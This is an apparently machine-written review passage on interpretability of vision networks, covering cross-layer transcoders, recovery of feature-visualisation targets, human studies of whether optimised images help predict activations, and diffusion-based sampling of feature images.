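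Most features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually in the layers around it. Their directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still drifted considerably. For example, a feature might have the direction (1, 0) in one layer and (0.6, 0.8) in the next. At a strength of 5, the second layer's activations are (3, 4), so the old direction gives a response of only 3, while the new one gives 5. A useful direction in one layer may therefore not work in another, even if the layers have the same number of channels.

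For feature visualisation, the most interesting part is the formula for *f*ᵢ, which before the rectifier is a weighted sum across layers plus a constant. Other objectives of this kind need weights chosen by hand or fitted to brain recordings, but a crosscoder learns them from the network's own activations. Lindsey and colleagues also put the layers on a common scale before training, so that a layer with large activations does not dominate. They worked with text and produced no optimised images.

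They had the impression that crosscoder features were about as easy to interpret as ordinary ones, but did not test this systematically. Crosscoders can also compare two models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the features exclusive to one model were often polysemantic and hard to interpret.

### Cross-layer dictionaries for images

A transcoder predicts the output of part of a network from that part's input, rather than reconstructing the input. In a transformer, this part is usually the MLP, a small network that processes each patch separately. A cross-layer transcoder uses features from one layer to help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Lindsey and colleagues tried an early version in 2024, and later work used such transcoders to trace how features influence one another in language models.

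In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on two versions of CLIP's image encoder. Each layer had its own features, and most versions of the transcoders kept only the 128 strongest per patch. The transcoders predict the MLP output of layer *j* by adding up contributions from layers 1 to *j*. Across three collections of images, the predictions accounted for 85 to 95 per cent of the variation in the MLP outputs. In the version they examined layer by layer, accuracy was highest in the first and last layers and lowest around two thirds of the way through.

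Because the prediction is a sum, the team could calculate each layer's share of it. A layer's share is the dot product of its contribution with the total, divided by the total's squared length. If one layer contributes (3, 0) and another (1, 2), the total is (4, 2), and their shares are 12/20 = 0.6 and 8/20 = 0.4. In CLIP, keeping only the four layers with the largest shares preserved most of the accuracy, while removing the top layer reduced it substantially.

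A researcher can use these shares to decide which layers to search. But the shares describe whole layers, so a large share does not mean that any single feature in the layer would give a clear image.

Accuracy is also a loose test of whether a transcoder computes the same thing as the network. Chatzoudis and colleagues report that replacing MLPs sometimes made CLIP more accurate, which can only happen if the replacement behaves differently. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced all 12 MLPs in a CLIP encoder with ordinary transcoders, each limited to one layer. On images of icons, accuracy fell only from 74.3 to 72.9 per cent, but the network's top answer changed for about one image in ten. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) accounts for such differences by showing the error as a separate item in its diagrams.

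Individual circuits give the clearest support for the idea that connections reveal meaning in image models. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), features for lines at different angles combine into curve detectors, in DINOv2 and CLIP as well as in an ordinary vision transformer. In another circuit, a feature for the bottom of the image and a feature for objects combine into a feature for the background at the bottom. Knowing the inputs makes the interpretation of the later feature more credible than its example photographs alone would. But these are selected cases, and the paper illustrates the features with photographs and patches, so it does not show what optimised images would look like.

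### Strong use without a clear meaning

A direction can be essential to the next layer and still be hard for a person to interpret. InceptionV1 has bottleneck layers, which reduce a layer's output to far fewer channels so that the filters that follow need less computation. The bottleneck is those filters' only input, yet Voss and colleagues report that its channels are often polysemantic. They often found it more helpful to skip the bottleneck and study the wider layer before it.

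A direction that the network uses strongly can also be too general to be informative. In the digit network that Praggastis and colleagues studied, one group of singular directions in an early layer gave strong signals for all ten digits. The network may well need these directions, but a strong signal along them does little to identify a digit.

The strength of a connection also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. In the two-channel example, suppose the activations of input channel 1 were ten times larger and the weights that multiply them were ten times smaller. The network would compute the same outputs, but the direction that the layer amplifies most would change from (0.32, 0.95) to about (0.005, 1), which is almost entirely output channel 2. A person's understanding of the network should not depend on the choice of scale. Putting the channels on a common scale first would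 remove this ambiguity, although different ways of measuring scale could still give different directions.

Connections are often more useful for predicting what a network will do than for finding directions with one meaning. Goh and colleagues noticed that a CLIP neuron used to recognise waste containers also responds to the word "trash". They overlaid the word on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of other things, and a classifier built on CLIP then labelled 95.4 per cent of them as waste containers. The connection had led them to a real weakness, but the same neuron also responds to necklaces, so its importance for one class did not mean that it detected only that class.

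A network may also group things by a property that people would not choose. Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in ResNet-50 that seems to respond to triangular shapes, including the blades of toy windmills and the ears of dogs. CLIP separated the windmills from the dogs, as most people probably would. PURE's attributions did not divide them this way, because the neuron appears to use the same shape in both. An image optimised for this neuron could therefore show triangular shapes without a windmill or a dog and still correctly represent what the neuron responds to.

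## Does the image show the direction that was asked for?

Few people would guess from an image of bare triangles that the ResNet-50 neuron responds to dogs' ears. There are three separate things to check about an optimised image:

- whether it activates the target direction
- whether it also activates much else
- whether it tells a person how the direction responds to ordinary photographs

A high final score shows only that the image activates the target, and very different images can have the same score. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* shows four pictures generated for one learned feature with an increasingly strong pull towards a text prompt. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the pictures looked quite different.

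### What else the image activates

Christian Reinbold and Rüdiger Westermann measured the unwanted activity in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*. They optimised 300 images for the 512-channel layer mixed4c. Half the targets were single channels, and the rest were random combinations of channels without negative weights, some dominated by a few channels and some spread over many. The cosine-weighted objective, with *n* = 2, already discouraged activity outside the target, but the finished images still produced activations about 45 degrees from the target, though the angle varied widely.

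When the activation vector is 45 degrees from the target direction, half of its squared length lies outside that direction. Suppose the target is one channel, and the image raises it to 10. The angle is 45 degrees if one other channel also reaches 10, or if 100 other channels each reach 1. In the first case the image probably contains another feature, while in the second it may have only a faint background.

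The angle also needs a baseline. Neither the targets nor the rectified activations contain negative numbers, which limits how far apart they can be. Two lists of 512 random numbers between 0 and 1 are typically 41 degrees apart, while a single channel is typically about 88 degrees from such a list. An angle of 45 degrees is therefore a good result when the target is a single channel, but a poor one when it is an even mixture of all 512.

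Some of the extra activity may be unavoidable. Reinbold and Westermann give the example of an image of stripes that activates a stripe detector and a cross detector equally, so the activations alone cannot show which detector was the target. But the stripe detector is already at its peak, while changing the stripes into crosses would activate the cross detector more strongly. Their method for recovering the target uses this difference.

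### Recovering the target from the finished image

If an image is at a peak of its objective, no small change to any pixel can raise the score. The correct weights must therefore make the channels' gradients cancel. Here is an example with two channels, two pixels and the plain dot product:

| Pixel to brighten | Rate for channel 1 | Rate for channel 2 | Combined rate with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
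| A | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| B | −0.6 | +0.3 | 0 |

Only weights in the ratio 1 to 2 cancel both rows. If the image's activations are (8, 5), an estimate of the target direction based on them would be off by 31 degrees.

For a real layer, the method works as follows.

1. Run the finished image through the network and record the activation of each channel.
2. Compute the gradient of each channel with respect to the image. This takes 512 backward passes and gives a table *J* with one row per channel.
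3. Find the weights *v*, scaled to length 1, that make the following vector as short as possible:

*v*ᵀ(*I* − ⅔*ŷŷ*ᵀ)*J*

Here *ŷ* is the activation vector scaled to length 1. The factor in brackets comes from differentiating the cosine-weighted objective with *n* = 2. Singular value decomposition gives the answer directly but not its sign, so the researchers treated *v* and −*v* as the same.

The recovered directions were about 10 degrees from the targets, with very few outliers. Recovery took about a second per image, compared with 17.3 seconds to make the image.

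In another test, the researchers optimised the finished images for 500 more steps with new targets. Almost all the images barely changed when the new target was the recovered direction, but when it was the image's own activations, many changed about as much as they did for a random target. An image's activations therefore don't reliably show what it was optimised for.

### When recovery fails

Without the cosine term, the method fails on large layers because the target is no longer the only direction whose gradients nearly cancel. An inactive channel may have no gradient, so putting all the weight on it also gives zero. If two channels always change together, giving them weights of 1 and −1 also makes their gradients cancel. A larger layer allows more of these false solutions. In mixed4c, recovery began to worsen at 96 channels, and beyond 256 channels most of the recovered directions were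 perpendicular to the target.

The cosine term helps because the factor in brackets shrinks anything along the image's own activations to a third of its length. This makes directions near those activations more likely to give the smallest result, unlike false solutions perpendicular to them, which it does not shrink. The method is therefore biased towards the activations, but it doesn't just return them, since its answers are much closer to the target than the activations are.

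Averaging over positions can also erase information. Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 9, 9, 0, 0. The filter's responses are 0, 9, 0, −9, 0, and their average is zero although the row contains two edges. For any row, the sum of this filter's responses depends only on the first and last pixels, so changing the pixels between them does not change the averaged objective.

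A rectifier prevents this by removing the −9. Taking the largest response in each group of three neighbours before averaging also works. In the example, this gives 9, 9 and 0, with an average of 6. Reinbold and Westermann compared this extra pooling step with plain averaging and with using a single position, on 80 channels of another network, DenseNet. Without the cosine term, recovery was almost perfect with the extra pooling step but failed with the other two methods. With the cosine term, all three worked.

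These results come from images optimised without random transformations. Switching from pixels to a Fourier parameterisation changed how the images looked but not the accuracy of recovery. Random transformations are harder to handle because the method requires an image at a peak of the original objective, and an image optimised to score well across many shifted and rotated copies may not be at one. The researchers left this problem to future work.

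An image can therefore contain nearly complete information about its target for someone who has the network's gradients, but a person looking at the image doesn't have them.

### How the network processes synthetic images

An optimised image might also reach a high activation by a different route from ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on the class outputs of InceptionV1, where the intended meaning of each unit is known. At every layer, they compared three pairs of images:

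- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- a photograph of a class and an image optimised for that class

They measured similarity with Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest. They then rescaled the results so that photographs of different classes scored 0 and photographs of the same class scored 1. For example, if the raw correlation were 0.3 for different classes, 0.5 for the same class and 0.35 for the optimised image, the optimised image would score (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

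In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0. An image optimised for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane was. The similarity rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. The result is good evidence that networks process visualisations and natural images along different paths to the class output. But a low score is not always a fault, because photographs of the same class often share backgrounds, which an image that shows only the cause of an activation should leave out. The test also covered only class outputs and the 2017 method. A method such as VITAL, which matches the activations of photographs, should score higher almost by design. Geirhos and colleagues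 describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, so passing it would not prove an image trustworthy.

They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead.

### What the extremes can establish

Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing exactly which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly, is not enough to predict the unit's response to other images.

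A weighted sum of two inputs, each between 0 and 1, shows why:

| Input | 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ | 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the maximum | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0), the minimum | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two sums have the same extremes, but one responds strongly to (1, 0) and the other weakly. Someone who knows only the extremes can't tell whether the response to (1, 0) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

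For a general network, guessing the midpoint is wrong by at most half the range, and no other way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error. Knowing that the network was trained or that it is piecewise linear does not help. The extremes are enough to determine a constant function or a linear function of one input. If a function is known to change slowly enough, they can also show whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

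The proof limits what can be guaranteed, but it does not measure how often people would be wrong about the units of a real network. People may also have more than the two images the proof considers. Several varied optimised images, or photographs with intermediate activations, would give them more information.

### Can people predict activations?

Experiments with people measure how useful the images are in practice. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that strongly inhibited it. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. The reference images were either optimised by the 2017 method or taken from ImageNet.

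In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues used a harder task. They covered part of a photograph with a grey or coloured square in one of two places, and participants chose which version would activate the channel more. Optimised images should help participants more than photographs do if they better isolate the cause of an activation.

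| Reference images | Correct when choosing between photographs | Correct when choosing between covered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | Near 50% | 60% |

Optimised images helped in both tasks, but photographs helped more in the first and about as much in the second. In the covering task, choosing the version that left the main object visible was correct 63 per cent of the time. The two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants on this test.

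The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 found a larger gap, 72 against 91 per cent. Experts did no better than other people, and channels chosen for their clear images did not differ significantly from random ones. The photographs in the test came from the two ends of the activation range, which made the task easier and may have favoured photographic references.

Participants can also succeed by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the range, which reveal little about a unit. People still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. They had probably worked out from the inhibiting images what the unit did not respond to. But elimination cannot fully explain the advantage of photographs.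 When Borowski and colleagues showed only one activating image and no inhibiting ones, photographs still did better, by 73 to about 65 per cent.

Newer methods may narrow the gap. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a covering test in which 174 participants did better with images from MACO than with those from the 2017 method. The test used class outputs, so the result may not apply to inner layers. Görgün and colleagues found a further improvement with VITAL, as described earlier.

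These prediction tests of optimised images all used single channels or class outputs. Borowski and colleagues left combinations of units for future work, and *Sparks of Explainability* suggests repeating its test with directions.

### Human tests of combined directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested combined directions, but with photographs. For each of 80 neurons in a network, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most, used non-negative matrix factorisation to divide the layer's activations into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine photographs for either the neuron or the direction, along with nine contrasting ones, and chose which of two new photographs matched.

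| Network and contrasting photographs | Single neurons | Combined directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, any class | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar classes where possible | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar classes where possible | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments made elimination harder by taking the contrasting photographs from the same or related classes. For instance, if every activating photograph shows a fish, the contrasting photographs show fish too, so people can't choose the right answer just because it is a fish. Combined directions kept their advantage, although the researchers thought the control only partly worked. People also found combined directions easier in deeper layers, but depth made no clear difference for single neurons.

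This is strong evidence that a combined direction can be easier to recognise than a nearby neuron. It does not show that an optimised image of the direction would help. The directions also came from photographs selected for one neuron, so factorising the whole layer might give different results.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* comes closer to testing optimised images of combined directions. It used features from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. Participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in each photograph. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or described it in words. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86. Because everyone saw the MACO image, photographs and maps together, the study cannot show how much the MACO image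 contributed.

It also found that people's confidence was a poor predictor of the clicking score. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, at 3.68 out of 5, but those features had the lowest score.

### Sampling images instead of maximising

The prediction tests compare existing images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, from May 2026, objects to the way researchers make them. Regularised feature visualisation usually maximises

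*s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

where *s* is the activation, *R* is a penalty, such as one on differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ is its weight. The same image is the most probable one if an image's probability is proportional to exp(*s*(*x*)) × exp(−λ*R*(*x*)). The second factor amounts to an assumption about which images are likely. A penalty on differences between pixels assumes that smooth images are likely, so an image for a gravel feature may come out too smooth.

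The most probable image can also look unlike almost every other image from the same distribution. Suppose an image's 150,528 colour values came from independent bell curves centred on zero, each with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable image would be all zeros, which is blank, while a typical image, treated as a vector, would have a length of about 388.

The paper proposes sampling many images instead, with probability

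*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(β*s*(*x*))

where *p* is the distribution of natural images and β sets the strength of the feature's influence. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to *p*, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose 90 per cent of natural images have an activation of 0, 9 per cent have 1, and 1 per cent have 2. If β makes each extra unit of activation ten times as likely, the relative weights become 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. The samples then contain about 32, 32 and 36 per cent of the three groups, whereas maximisation would keep only the last.

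To draw such samples, the researchers use EnergyDPS, which steers an existing diffusion model, an image generator like Stable Diffusion. At each noise-removal step, it estimates the finished picture, computes how to raise the feature's activation, and adjusts the current picture accordingly. It needs no text prompt, unlike DiffExplainer, which searches for a prompt that makes the generator produce images that activate the feature.

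The comparison on 100 features used a transcoder trained on a layer of DINOv3, and the team adjusted each method to reach a similar activation. Four people and two AI models rated sets of four images on a scale from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a shared concept, without being told which method had made them.

| Method | Average activation | Image quality (QualiCLIP) | Human rating | GPT-5.4 rating | Gemini rating |
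|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS did best in every rating, and the raters' descriptions of its images also agreed most. On NRQM, a second measure of image quality, it scored only slightly higher than DiffExplainer (6.78 against 6.75).

The ratings show that the images are clearer, but not that people interpret the features correctly. The raters did not have to predict activations, and the comparison did not include photographs, which did so well in the earlier tests. EnergyDPS replaces a hand-made assumption with one learned by a generator. The paper acknowledges that this can favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on. EnergyDPS is also slower than ordinary optimisation and needs more memory.

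### Checks for a combined direction

Four checks cover most of what a researcher would want to know about an optimised image of a combined direction, but no published test covers all of it.

The researcher can first optimise from several random starts and record each component's activation as well as the total. The same total can come from a real mixture or almost entirely from one channel, as with Lucid's art and fluffy channels, so it helps to compare each component's activation with the level it reaches when optimised alone. With hundreds of channels, the researcher can record the largest components and the angle between the activations and the target. It also helps to list the strongest channels outside the target, because the angle doesn't show whether the activity there comes from one strong channel or many weak ones.

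For the next check, the researcher can divide the whole activation range into ten bands, draw a few natural photographs from each, and ask someone who has seen only the optimised images to put the photographs in order of activation. Including photographs of the same classes in different bands makes it harder to succeed by recognising the class. If the order is right only at the top of the range, the optimised images show an extreme case and are a poor guide to ordinary responses. This check can also reveal that the target direction includes background features, which may not be apparent from a probe's accuracy.

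Finally, the researcher can test whether the direction affects the output. Colin and colleagues did this by multiplying each direction by the gradient of the class logit. In ResNet-50, their combined directions mattered about as much as the matching neurons, and slightly more in VGG16.

A more direct test is to add a small amount of the direction to the network's activations and see which logits rise. Removing the direction entirely is riskier because it can leave activations that the layer cannot produce. For example, if the activations are (10, 5) and the direction is (0.8, 0.6), removal leaves (1.2, −1.6), but a rectified layer has no negative outputs. For both tests, the researcher should try random directions with changes of the same size. If these change the logits just as much, the network probably makes no special use of the original direction, even if its image is clear.
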